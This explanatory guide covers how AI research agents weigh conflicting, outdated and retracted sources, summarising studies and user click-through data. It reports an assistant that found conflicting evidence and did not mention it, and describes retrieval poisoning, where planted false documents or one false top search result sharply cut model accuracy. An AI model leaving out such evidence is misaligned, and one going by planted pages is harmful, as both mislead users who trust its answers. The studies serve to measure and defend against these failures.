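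An AI summary is the right source only for claims about what the chatbot wrote. A journalist investigating a chatbot's mistakes, for example, needs its exact words, and its answer is a primary source for them. The journalist should save the full answer with the date, the prompt and the name of the model, because it may be impossible to get the same answer again.

An agent can also rely on an AI summary without citing it. In some research systems, one agent reads a long report and sends a short summary to a second, which writes the answer. The second agent then cites a report it has never seen, like an author who copies a reference from someone else's article. If the first agent leaves out that a figure covers only 47 countries, the second has no way to know. The first agent should therefore send the relevant passages along with its summary, and the second should write from the passages.

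## What should an agent say when reliable sources disagree?

An agent can trace every claim to its original source and still find that those sources disagree. One survey might put a city's unemployment rate at 4.8% and another at 5.3%, or one historian might blame a war on a king and another on his ministers. The agent first has to work out why the sources differ, because presenting both sides is appropriate when historians disagree about a cause but not when one source contains a misprint.

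### Why sources disagree

Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, sorted the ways that search results for a question can relate to one another into five categories, and proposed a different response to each:

| Category | Example question | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer plainly, without hedging |
| Complementary information | Who has the biggest airport? | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate |
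| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Describe the debate neutrally |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? | Give the newest figure, and perhaps mention older ones |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the inaccurate source |

Some answers seem to conflict but are complementary, meaning one person could reasonably agree with all of them at once. For example, King Fahd International Airport in Saudi Arabia covers the most land, while Atlanta's airport handles the most passengers, so either could be called the biggest.

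Agents are especially likely to see conflicts that aren't there if they read only the short extracts on a search page. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", the extracts gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. In the full articles, these dates referred to different things, such as the founding of separate divisions and the release of the first cars. Before deciding that two sources disagree, an agent should check that they describe the same thing, place and time, and use the same method of counting.

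Chen and colleagues tested a fact-checking agent on a claim that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States. Without the news agency's instructions, the agent found that people were generally encouraged to get vaccinated and that members of the armed forces were required to. It labelled this evidence as conflicting, although the encouragement and the requirement applied to different people and so did not conflict. With the instructions, it checked who had authority over vaccination, found that it was mainly state and local governments, and correctly rejected the claim.

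The category for opinions and research outcomes combines disagreements that need different kinds of answers, such as "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" and "Is paracetamol more effective than placebo?". No measurement will settle the first, so an agent can only describe the main positions and who holds them. The second is about measurements, and the results of paracetamol trials can differ because of chance, the dose or the kind of pain the patients had. A neutral summary would leave the reader to work out which trials to believe, so the agent should look for a systematic review or, if there isn't one, explain which trials were larger or better designed.

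When a source is wrong, the agent can sometimes work out why. One page gave the release date of season 5 of *Prison Break* as 30 May 2017. Another said that the season premiered on 4 April and ended on 30 May, so the first page had probably given the date of the last episode. An agent that notices this can give the April date without mentioning the May one.

### Can models tell the difference?

To test models on these categories, Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions, mostly from datasets they expected to produce conflicts, with an average of nine search results each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled every question and discussed their disagreements, and a third reviewed the result. They found only five cases of misinformation, possibly because search engines rank such pages lower, so the dataset is of little use for testing how models handle plain errors.

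The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified the right category for 65% of the questions. The researchers also had models write answers, and used another model to judge whether each answer suited its category. This judge agreed with people on 89 of 100 examples. These are the shares of suitable answers from a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before it responds:

| Category | Ordinary instructions | Model first names the category | Model is told the correct category |
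|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78% | 75% | 90% |
| Complementary information | 83% | 83% | 95% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74% | 76% | 80% |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36% | 73% | 88% |

Naming the category first doubled the model's score on conflicting opinions and research, but made little difference elsewhere. Cattan and colleagues read 40 of the unsuitable answers and found that the model often hedged when the sources agreed or when one was merely out of date, but gave only one side, or strongly favoured one, when the sources really did conflict.

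A citation audit would have missed most of this, because under the ordinary instructions the search results supported 96% of the factual sentences in an average answer.

The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may score higher. But a high score would not show that a model weighs evidence well, because the judge rewarded neutral summaries even on questions where the evidence might favour one answer, such as the paracetamol question.

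### The possible answers

A lorry driver asks an agent for a bridge's weight limit. A road atlas gives 12 tonnes and a guide for haulage companies gives 15. Both publications are reputable, and the agent has confirmed that both figures apply to the same bridge and kind of vehicle.

The agent could name each source and report its figure, as Wikipedia's editors do when sources disagree. This is honest and lets the driver decide, but the driver may know less than the agent about which publication to trust. Naming the source can also make an established fact look like an opinion. For example, "According to NASA, the Moon orbits the Earth" would suggest to a reader that someone disagrees.

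A range works well for a quantity that researchers can only estimate, such as irrigation's share of the world's crops, which could be anywhere from 18% to 50%. A range would be misleading for the bridge's weight limit, because "between 12 and 15 tonnes" suggests that the limit could be 13, which neither publication states. If the agent gave the average, 13.5 tonnes, it would be making up a number.

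The agent could also favour one source and give its reasons: "The limit is probably 12 tonnes, according to the road atlas, which took its figures from the highway authority last year. A haulage guide gives 15 tonnes without naming a source." This is usually the most helpful answer if the reasons are good, because the driver gets a figure and can still check how the agent chose it.

Finally, the agent could abstain, which makes sense if neither source is clearly better and a mistake would be dangerous. It should still describe the conflict so that a driver, for example, knows to phone the highway authority. A driver told only that the agent couldn't find the limit may try another app and get the wrong figure.

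### Weighing two sources

An agent can decide how strongly to favour a source by estimating how often each one is right about claims of this kind. Suppose the atlas is right 90% of the time and the haulage guide 70%, and that their errors are independent. Suppose also that the limit must be either 12 or 15 tonnes, and that both values were equally likely before the agent checked the sources.

If the limit is 12 tonnes, the atlas is right and the guide is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. If it is 15 tonnes, the atlas is wrong and the guide is right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The probability that the limit is 12 tonnes is therefore:

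0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79%

Now suppose the agent finds two websites that copied the guide's figure. Copies add no evidence, so the probability should stay at 79%. An agent that mistook them for independent sources, each right 70% of the time, would instead calculate:

(0.9 × 0.3³) / (0.9 × 0.3³ + 0.1 × 0.7³) ≈ 41%

It would now favour 15 tonnes, although nobody had produced new evidence about the bridge. If the two websites had each checked the limit for themselves, 41% would have been correct.

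The calculation also leaves out the possibility that both publications are wrong. If there were ten equally likely values, and a mistaken source were equally likely to give any of the wrong ones, the probability that the limit is 12 tonnes would fall to about 74%, with a 19% chance that it is 15 tonnes and a 7% chance that it is something else.

An agent will rarely know a publication's accuracy this precisely. If the atlas were right only 80% of the time, the original answer of 79% would fall to 63%. Unless the agent has measured these rates, it should write "probably 12 tonnes" instead of giving a percentage.

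The most probable value is also not always the one to act on. Suppose instead that the atlas gave 15 tonnes and the guide 12. There would then be a 79% chance that the limit was 15 tonnes, but the driver of a 14-tonne lorry would still have about a one-in-five chance of being over the limit. The agent should warn this driver and suggest checking with the highway authority or taking another route. For a student writing about local bridges, it could give 15 tonnes and mention the other figure in a note.

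### Due weight and false balance

Many disagreements involve dozens of sources, and the agent has to decide how much space each view deserves. Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, an article should represent all majority and significant-minority views in reliable sources, roughly in proportion to their prominence ("due weight"). Editors can leave out the views of a tiny minority, except in articles about those views. Sources don't have to be neutral, so an editor can use a partisan book as long as the article treats the whole range of views fairly.

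False balance is the mistake of presenting views as equally well supported when they are not. Suppose ten large trials found that a food supplement did not prevent colds, and one trial of 40 people found that it did. An agent could write "Studies disagree about whether the supplement prevents colds" and cite a trial on each side. The sentence is true and both citations support it, but most readers would conclude that the question is open. "Ten large trials found no benefit, while one trial of 40 people did" is only slightly longer and describes the evidence much better.

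A lone positive trial is also less surprising than it may seem. With the usual threshold for statistical significance, a trial of a useless treatment has about a 2.5% chance of finding a benefit by luck. The chance that at least one of 11 such trials does so is:

1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 24%

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a minority view that has good evidence. Greenberg studied a muscle-disease literature in which one laboratory's papers received nearly all the citations. An agent that gave each view space in proportion to its citations would have barely mentioned the contrary results.

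Wikipedia's editors weigh views by prominence partly because they are not supposed to draw their own conclusions from the evidence. An agent that is allowed to draw conclusions can do better by considering how much independent evidence supports each view. It should tell the reader when it does this, since "most researchers believe this, but the evidence comes from one laboratory" is partly the agent's own assessment.

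Reporting both sides is informative when knowing about the disagreement could reasonably change what the reader does. In the example about fasting and diabetes, one source reported that small studies had found weight loss and a reduced need for insulin, while another advised people with diabetes against the diet. Someone with diabetes needs to know both, because a diet could help many patients and still be dangerous for some of them.

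Reporting both answers becomes a way of avoiding judgment when the agent could have settled the matter with one more search, or when it already has good reason to prefer one answer and doesn't tell the reader. A developer could test for this by separately asking the agent how likely it thinks each answer is. If the agent gives one answer a 95% probability but presents the two as equals in its report, it has left out information the reader would want.

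When a user asks directly about a view that almost no expert holds, the agent should describe the view accurately, much as a Wikipedia article on it would, and explain why most experts reject it. If the agent refused to describe it, the user would be left to learn about it only from its supporters.

### How models handle conflicting documents

Asking a model to be balanced may not achieve much. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) gave three models passages from both sides of 100 disputed questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. The prompt asked for a three-paragraph report on the topic and did not mention the dispute. Between 51% and 54% of the claims in the reports were supported by one passage and contradicted by another. Telling the models to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered this share by less than two percentage points. A longer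 set of rules helped no more, and one model, Qwen3-32B, did worse with it.

These figures may make the models look more one-sided than they were. The scoring software splits a report into simple claims, so "one designer recommends infinite scrolling, while another advises against it" can become two claims, each contradicted by a passage. A model that names who holds each view could therefore get a poor score, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

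Telling a model about a specific conflict worked better. In a separate multiple-choice experiment, the researchers had models answer using search results, checked the answers for conflicts with those results, and let the models try again. On the questions where the check found a conflict, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had first given 50 wrong answers and 171 right ones. It corrected 37 of the wrong answers and changed only 5 of the right ones to wrong ones. A developer could use the same approach in an agent by having a separate checker look for sources that contradict each claim as well as sources that support it.

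In one of the experiment's failures, a model correctly answered that only importing and selling gum are illegal in Singapore. It then changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative pages stated that chewing it was illegal too.

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) found in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* that the number of documents on each side also affected the models they tested. They combined 500 ambiguous questions from an existing dataset, AmbigDocs, with real web pages and with pages in which they had replaced the correct answer with a false one. For example, "When was Michael Jordan born?" has two right answers, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. A model passed only if it gave every right answer in the dataset and none of the planted ones.

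Llama 3.3 70B gave passing answers to 33% of the questions when it read all the documents together. The researchers then gave each document to a separate copy of the model. The copies debated their answers for up to three rounds, and another copy summarised the debate after each round. This helps preserve an answer that appears in only one document, because one copy reads only that document. The debate raised Llama's score only to 34%, but it raised Qwen2.5 72B's from 21% to 26%.

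Even with no false documents, the ordinary method did up to 8% worse when one right answer had three supporting documents and the other had one, because the models tended to leave out the less common answer. The debate method handled this imbalance better, but it may not work as well on more natural text. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapted the debate method to conflicts between Chinese and English documents. The adapted version did better than a single request to a model on the original test, but worse once the researchers removed obvious cues from the documents.

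A single false article can mislead an agent if it appears first in the search results. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested models using 15,476 articles about four imaginary worlds, so that they could not answer from memory. The agents could search and read without limit, and several articles typically supported the truth. Putting one false article at the top of the first search results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65% to 18%.

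GPT-5 averaged 6.6 tool calls with the false article present, barely more than the 6.5 without it, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool got 98% right without the false article and 93% with it, though this was a small sample from one world. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and its instructions did not ask it to look for confirmation, so a more recent agent with better instructions might do much better. Developers still have good reason to require a second, differently worded search before an agent relies on the first page it finds.

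An agent can also handle evidence poorly even when its answer is correct. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers that had passed a correctness check, all from Yuanbao, a search assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. In 33% of them, the assistant cited several pages that did not provide independent support. In another 12.5%, it found conflicting evidence but did not mention it.

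The researchers used their checks as a training reward. An answer gets a higher reward if it cites a relevant source, cites at least two sources, and cites sources that are independent of each other. It then has to identify any conflict, attribute each side to its source, and weigh the sources' authority, age and consistency. After this training, the share of a small model's answers that passed every check rose from 5% to 10%, and the share that passed at least the first four rose from 19% to 40%.

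This suggests that developers can train agents to handle conflicting sources better, though most answers still failed. Zhao and colleagues did not reward the model for being correct, so their scores don't show whether its answers became more accurate. Requiring two sources is also too strict for some claims. An agent that cited only the official census for a city's population would fail, even though a second source would probably have copied its figure from the census.

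### When a source contradicts the model's own knowledge

Sometimes the sources agree with one another but contradict what the model learned in training. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) and *ClashEval* (2024) were early studies of how models respond to such sources. The first title describes two errors a model can make. It can accept whatever is in the sources, or it can disregard them in favor of what it learned in training.

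More recent tests suggest that models often adopt the claims in a document they are given, even when those claims are wrong. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) took questions that a model could answer correctly by itself and gave it a document with a wrong answer. The models were free to use their own knowledge, but a Qwen model was right only 8.2% of the time and a Llama model 12.0%.

Models are slightly less likely to follow a document that contradicts them if they state their own answer first. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), Claude still followed the document 85.1% of the time after stating an answer, and GPT-5.5 did so 84.0% of the time. Both followed it more often when they saw the document alone. Models followed the document less often when the fact was famous, such as who directed *The Dark Knight*. *IRB* (2026) found that models trained to reason before answering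 were better at keeping to correct knowledge when a search returned the wrong documents.

These numbers do not mean that models should generally trust themselves more. A model that ignored every document would get a perfect score on a test that used only false documents and questions it could already answer, but it would be useless for recent events or subjects it knows little about. In medicine, *CLEAR* (2026) found that retrieved evidence helped most when the model's own knowledge was weak, but warned against trusting it by default.

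A better approach is to estimate how reliable the model's knowledge is on the specific question. The method in *Don't Pick a Winner* has the model write down what it knows before it answers, and repeats this six times. A statement that appears in all six runs is less likely to be a guess than one that appears only once. A small trained model then estimates the probability that each statement is true, based partly on the number of runs it appears in.

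*TrustMargin* (2026) compares an answer from the model's memory with one that uses the retrieved passages. It first measures how plausible each answer is to the model without the passages. It then measures how much the passages support each answer to the question, after correcting for how likely the passages make that answer even when the question is left out. Without this correction, a name could look like the answer just because a passage mentions it often.

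An agent can then weigh its own knowledge in the same way as any other source. If it remembers a limit of 15 tonnes for the bridge, and is right about such local facts 60% of the time, the probability that the limit is 12 tonnes falls only from 79% to 72%. If the agent learned the figure from the haulage guide during training, its memory is just another copy of the guide, so the probability should not change.

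Readers cannot check an agent's memory, however confident the agent is. When a source contradicts what the agent remembers, the agent should therefore treat the conflict mainly as a reason to search further. For example, if a web page gives a drug dose ten times higher than the agent expected, the agent should find the official label and cite it.

If the agent finds no better source, it may still be able to set an article aside because of an error the reader can see, such as a bridge's opening date given as 2091 or shares of a budget that add up to 140%. The agent can point out the error and decline to use the figure, and the reader can check the article to confirm it.

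The hardest case is when the agent doubts a page that has no visible fault. For a minor detail, the agent can report the figure with a warning, such as "The article gives 40 metres, which conflicts with the model's training data. No second source confirms either figure." For a drug dose, it should withhold the figure and explain why, because some readers would use the figure despite a warning.

The agent should never quietly replace the page's figure with its own and keep the citation. The footnote would then lead to a page with a different number, and the reader would have no way to know that the agent had overruled the page's figure.

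## How should an agent handle sources that may be out of date?

An agent can cite a reliable source that directly supports its claim and still mislead the reader if the source is out of date. For example, an agent might find a council web page from 2024 that names Maria Silva as the town's mayor. The page is official and was correct when the council published it, but the town may have elected somebody else since. The agent may not notice a conflict, because the old page could be the only one it finds.

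### How sources become outdated

An election changes the world and leaves the page as it was. Sources can also become outdated in other ways, which an agent has to look for in different places:

| What happened | Example | Where an agent can find out |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed after publication | The town elected a new mayor | A later source on the same fact |
| The publisher corrected or withdrew the source | A journal retracted a study | The publisher's own page, or a database of retractions |
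| Later research overturned the source | A larger trial found no benefit | Newer reviews, and papers that cite the study |
| The page changed or disappeared | The council redesigned its website | An archived copy |

An out-of-date source can still support claims about the time it describes. A 2024 web page that names a city's mayor is still good evidence of who held the office that year, even after a later election. This doesn't apply to a study retracted for invented data, because it was never good evidence.

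Overturned research is often the hardest to notice, since journals seldom mark a paper just because a later one reached a different result. For example, an agent that read only the 2015 review of citation errors in medicine would have had little reason to doubt its inflated error rate.

When a page disappears, the claim may be as true as ever. The reader has only lost the means of checking it.

### The dates attached to a claim

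On 1 October, an agent reads a newspaper article from 10 September, which reports that a city's unemployment rate was 4.8% in July. The training data of the agent's model ended in January. The claim therefore has four dates:

- July, when the fact held
- 10 September, when the newspaper published it
- 1 October, when the agent read it
- January, when the model's training data ended

Readers mostly need to know the date a figure describes. If an article reports that unemployment was 4.8% in July, that statement will still be true next year, unless the statistics office revises the figure. An agent that cites the article for "As of 1 October, unemployment is 4.8%" is attributing a claim to it that it didn't make.

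An agent can easily mistake a source's publication date for the date of the fact it reports. A "last updated" date can be more misleading, since a website may change it after correcting a typo. In finance, a correct value is often wrong a day later, according to *LiveSearch* (2026), a test of financial search agents, and search results can mix values from different reporting periods.

When a source contradicts the agent's memory, the facts may have changed after the agent's training ended. If a page from September names an unfamiliar head of a company, for example, the company may have a new boss. The agent also needs its software to supply today's date, or it can't tell how old its own knowledge is.

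### How quickly facts expire

A simple model shows how much a source's age matters. If facts of a given kind change at a constant yearly rate h, the probability that a statement t years old still holds is:

e^(−ht)

The average time before a change is 1/h years. For an office that people hold for four years on average, h is 0.25, so a two-year-old page is right with probability e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The formula also gives the oldest page an agent can use if it wants to be at least 95% sure, which is about 0.051/h years. These are the results for some illustrative averages:

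| Kind of fact | Average time before it changes | Chance that a two-year-old page is still right | Oldest page for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price in a shop | 3 months | 0.03% | 5 days |
| The holder of an office | 4 years | 61% | 75 days |
| A company's head office | 20 years | 90% | 1 year |
| A country's capital | 200 years | 99% | 10 years |

For a physical constant, h is practically zero, so the page's age hardly matters, although physicists publish more precise measurements. Errors add up quickly when a page contains many facts. If a two-year-old page lists the holders of ten such offices, which change hands independently, the chance that the whole list is still right is below 1%.

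The model assumes that the page was right to begin with and that a change is equally likely at any time, which isn't true of many offices. If mayors serve fixed four-year terms, a page written the day after an election will probably still be right two years later, but a page written a year before the next election may well be wrong after two years. An agent that knows the election date should use it instead of the formula. Some facts also change back, as when a museum closes for repairs and reopens.

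Developers can't estimate h just by counting how often web pages change. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a test that fetched the top search results for thousands of questions, then fetched them again up to a week later. The test counted a page as changed if its main text differed at all. For questions with timeless answers, pages had an estimated half-life of only 22 days, meaning half of them would change in that time, even though the answers stayed the same. These figures can help a developer decide when to fetch a page again, but they don't measure how long a fact stays true.

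### Old and new passages side by side

Early research focused on models that could not look anything up. In *FreshLLMs*, Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) tested models on questions whose answers never change, change over several years or change within about a year, and on questions with a false premise. GPT-4, whose training data ended in 2021, answered 28.6% correctly under a strict standard that allowed no false or outdated statements. Its score rose to 75.6% when the researchers gave it Google results labelled with their dates. On the fastest-changing questions, it rose from 12.0% to 59.2%.

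Tests of this kind also go out of date. *LiveNewsBench* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.3% on the latest version of these questions without searching, but only 20.5% on a new set about recent news. The gap may be partly because the news questions are harder, but a good score on the older test no longer shows that a model can find current information.

Searches return old pages as well as new ones. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, compared monthly copies of Wikipedia to find facts that had changed, and wrote questions about them. They gave each model one passage with the current answer and one with the outdated answer. They showed the date each passage was last modified, gave the current date, and told the model to prioritise the newest information. The models could also reply that they were unsure.

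| Model | Right, newest passage first | Wrong, newest passage first | Right, oldest passage first | Wrong, oldest passage first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.1% | 6.2% | 75.1% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3% | 15.8% | 63.7% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.1% | 34.3% | 70.0% | 8.5% |

Putting the newest passage first helped both Llama models but badly hurt Qwen, so developers should test passage order on their own model. Irrelevant passages were much less harmful than outdated ones. Llama 70B was still right 92.6% of the time when given the current passage and six irrelevant ones.

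These models are small and now old. The outdated passages were earlier versions of the same articles, which made them unusually similar to the current ones. Newer models may do better, but the results show that putting a date on each passage doesn't guarantee that a model will use the date.

### Changes that the user doesn't mention

An agent may be good at finding changes but still not look for them. In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether the Bayeux Tapestry Museum would be open, and it found that the museum was closed until October 2027. When they asked for an itinerary for a trip to Normandy, it recommended the museum as an afternoon stop.

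To test whether models that can search discover recent changes, researchers collected deaths and departures from office between February and June 2026, after the models' training data ended. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died in March, the direct question was whether he was alive, and the indirect one asked for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword to a book. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model, with search turned off, recommended the person in all three of its answers. If the model left the person out when it could search, it had probably discovered the change.

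These are the shares of correct responses for the six models that the researchers tested with their providers' own search tools, at a high reasoning setting:

| Model | Death, direct question | Death, indirect question | Left office, direct question | Left office, indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
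| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 74.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 72.2% |

The researchers also ran the models with a shared search tool that recorded every query. In 13 of 15 set-ups, at least three-quarters of the failures about deaths occurred when the agent had not run any search that could have revealed the death. More reasoning helped mainly because it led the models to search.

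Error rates in ordinary use should be much lower, since the researchers chose requests for which each model's first answer was wrong. But the failures show why an agent should consider more than how often a fact changes when deciding what to check. The models checked whether people still held an office more often than whether they were alive, perhaps because offices change hands routinely. Phukan and colleagues suggest also weighing how much the answer depends on the assumption. If there is a 5% chance that a proposed speaker has died since the model's training ended, a search is worthwhile because it takes little effort and an invitation could upset the person's family.

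Checking assumptions has limits too. An agent planning a safari could confirm that a wildlife reserve is open and still recommend a bad trip if a drought has driven the animals away. Besides checking that a place is open, the agent should search for recent news about it.

### Retracted papers

In May 2025, a Springer Nature journal published a paper that analyzed 51 studies and claimed that ChatGPT had a large positive effect on learning. The publisher retracted the paper (withdrew it from the scientific record) nearly a year later because of discrepancies in the analysis, and by then it had 504 citations, according to an Ars Technica report reposted on SoylentNews.

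Journals retract papers for plagiarism, duplicate publication or breaches of ethics as well as for wrong findings, so the agent should read the retraction notice. If the problem was duplicate publication, the agent can cite the other version.

Training data for language models often includes retracted papers without any mention of their retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training models, contains about 12,000 of the 38,000 retracted papers the study searched for. For 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction.

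Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, had ChatGPT 4o-mini assess the quality of 217 well-known papers that were retracted or otherwise in doubt. They asked about each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. They also asked ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and about two-thirds of the answers were positive.

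The quality test did not ask about retraction, so the model may have had that information and not reported it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models directly about 161 retracted papers. The models identified only 12–18% as retracted, although journals had retracted all of them well before the models' training data ended. They very rarely labelled a sound paper as retracted.

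Products that can search have an easier task, but many did badly in tests from 2025. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) tested nine free tools with five questions about each of 15 retracted papers, including whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight papers. Three tools made for research (Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS) did not answer all five correctly for any paper. The researchers suggest that some of these tools may rely on databases that are not regularly updated.

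Better retraction data can greatly reduce how often an agent cites retracted papers. In a test by MIT Technology Review, whose report the AI Incident Database reproduces, Consensus cited 18 retracted papers without a warning. After the company added several sources of retraction data, Consensus cited only five in a test of the same papers. *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, by the blogger aarontay, describes a small test in which the research tool Undermind detected a retraction when the paper's title in its database included the word "RETRACTED". OpenAI's and Google's deep research agents did well.

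An agent should therefore look up each paper's retraction status instead of relying on a model's memory. In another sample from the training data study, OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, correctly marked 392 of 397 retracted papers. The check is quick, yet other authors had cited 53% of those papers at least a year after they were retracted.

*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for how well an AI system handles retractions:

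1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning / all citations that support a claim)

A report can be scored by the share of its supporting citations that have not been retracted. An agent loses no points for writing "a 2025 analysis, since retracted, claimed that ChatGPT improves learning", because it isn't citing the analysis as support. But a report with 50 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper, scores 98% even if its main conclusion depends on that paper. A developer should also check which claims would lose their support if the retracted papers were removed.

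### Looking for a later source

The agent with the 2024 page about Maria Silva should first consider how fast the fact can change and how much harm a mistake would do. Mayors change every few years, so if the user wants to write to the mayor, it is worth searching for who holds the office now. The agent could usually skip the search if the user only wants the town's founding date.

An agent checking whether a fact is still current should leave the old answer out of its search query, so "mayoral election result" is a better query than "Mayor Maria Silva". In tests by Phukan and colleagues, searches for a person's recent activities often found events from before the fact changed, which made the old fact look current.

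Next, the agent should check whether the source has been corrected or withdrawn, preferably on the publisher's website, since copies elsewhere may lack the notice. For a scientific claim, it should also look for newer reviews and for later papers that cite the study.

Finding nothing newer is reassuring only if the search would probably have found a change. Suppose the chance that Silva is still mayor is 61% before the search. If the search would have revealed a successor 90% of the time, finding none raises this to:

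0.61 / (0.61 + 0.39 × 0.1) ≈ 94%

If the search would have revealed a successor only half the time, as might happen in a town with no local newspaper, the figure is 76%. The agent should then give the date and the gap in its evidence: "The council listed Maria Silva as mayor in May 2024. A search in October 2026 found no later source."

### Why the newest source is not always the best

When Ouyang and colleagues made the search engine favour recent pages, the agent saw fewer outdated answers but also missed more of the current ones. Without this preference, the first five results included a page with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with the outdated answer for 88%. With it, the figures fell to 70% and 50%, respectively.

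A recent date can also be misleading. An article from this morning may repeat a population figure from a ten-year-old census, while last year's official estimate is more current. A small new trial does not overturn a systematic review just because it is newer. If the user asks who was mayor in 2024, an old council page may be the best source.

The agent should compare the dates each source's information applies to, and prefer the later source only if it is about the same thing and at least as reliable. If an older source is more reliable but a newer one suggests that something has changed, the agent can report both with their dates.

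### Dead links and archived copies

A citation that was correct when the agent wrote it may no longer support its claim later. *EverydayBench* (2026) tests agents on everyday online tasks and judges their claims against the live pages they cite. When the researchers judged the same set of answers to 77 tasks again, the average score fell from 69.0% to 63.0% after 20 days and 61.4% after 30. The details that change on such pages typically include prices, review counts and available dates.

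An archived copy lets a reader check what was on the page when the agent read it. An auditor needs this to tell whether the agent misread its source. A user about to book a hotel needs the live page, because it helps show whether the claim still holds.

The agent should save a copy of a page when reading it, because public archives may not have one. The Wayback Machine stores pages only as they were at particular moments, and links to pages it never saved lead to an error, as *TimeWarp* (2026) points out. The archive also limits how many requests a user can make. A citation should ideally include the original link, a link to the archived copy, the date the agent read the page and the passage that supports the claim. For a Wikipedia article, the agent can link to the exact version it read. If it cannot share a copy of a page behind a paywall, a short quotation with the title, author and date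 will help readers find the text elsewhere.

A claim can still be attributable when its link is dead, because the page may have moved or a library may hold the same document. But the agent should try to find out why the page disappeared before it replaces the link with an archived copy. If a health agency took down advice because it was dangerous, the archive will still have the old text, without a warning.

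## Does anyone check the sources, and what follows when a citation fails?

An agent can supply a link, an archived copy and the exact passage behind a claim, but readers are still relying on the agent until somebody opens this material, and most readers seem never to do so.

### What people say and what they do

In a British survey, 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link in an answer (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*). The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview, a summary above the ordinary results, and 37% for AI Mode, Google's more conversational search. Press Gazette reports that the polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 people for the Association of Online Publishers, which represents British publishers and has an interest in clicks.

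An intention to click doesn't show that someone checks claims, since people also click to read more. The Brussels Times overlooked this distinction when it reported that 26% of users click on chatbots' links to verify the information. Its account, which relied on Press Gazette's, also attributed the 34% figure for AI Overviews to AI Mode.

In recorded browsing, people rarely clicked the links in Google's AI summaries. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) examined the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. Their Google searches included 12,593 that produced an AI summary. They clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages and an ordinary search result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

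Pew probably missed some clicks. The analysts reran the searches in April to see the summaries, recorded at most three links from each, and looked only at the next page a person visited. But even if they had missed four clicks for every one they counted, the rate would have been only 5%.

Surveys and browsing data differ partly because people misremember what they do or give the answer that makes them look careful. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) warns of this in its own survey. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, 42% of the survey's respondents who get news from chatbots said they always or often click through to the original source.

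Another difference is that surveys count people, while Pew counted visits. Someone who clicks a link in one answer out of 20 can truthfully tell a survey that they click links, but their click rate in the browsing data would be only 5%.

In an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, 42% of the participants who saw answers with citations checked at least one citation during the session. But they checked citations in only 10% of the answers that had any. Checking meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the web address, so participants may have read a source for even fewer answers.

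Even when asked to judge an answer, people rarely open its sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 students assessed the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. They clicked references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of only about 12%, but were still satisfied with most of the answers. Changing the layout may not help much. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of displaying sources, including a sidebar and cards that appear on hover, and participants opened the full text less than once per round with all of them.

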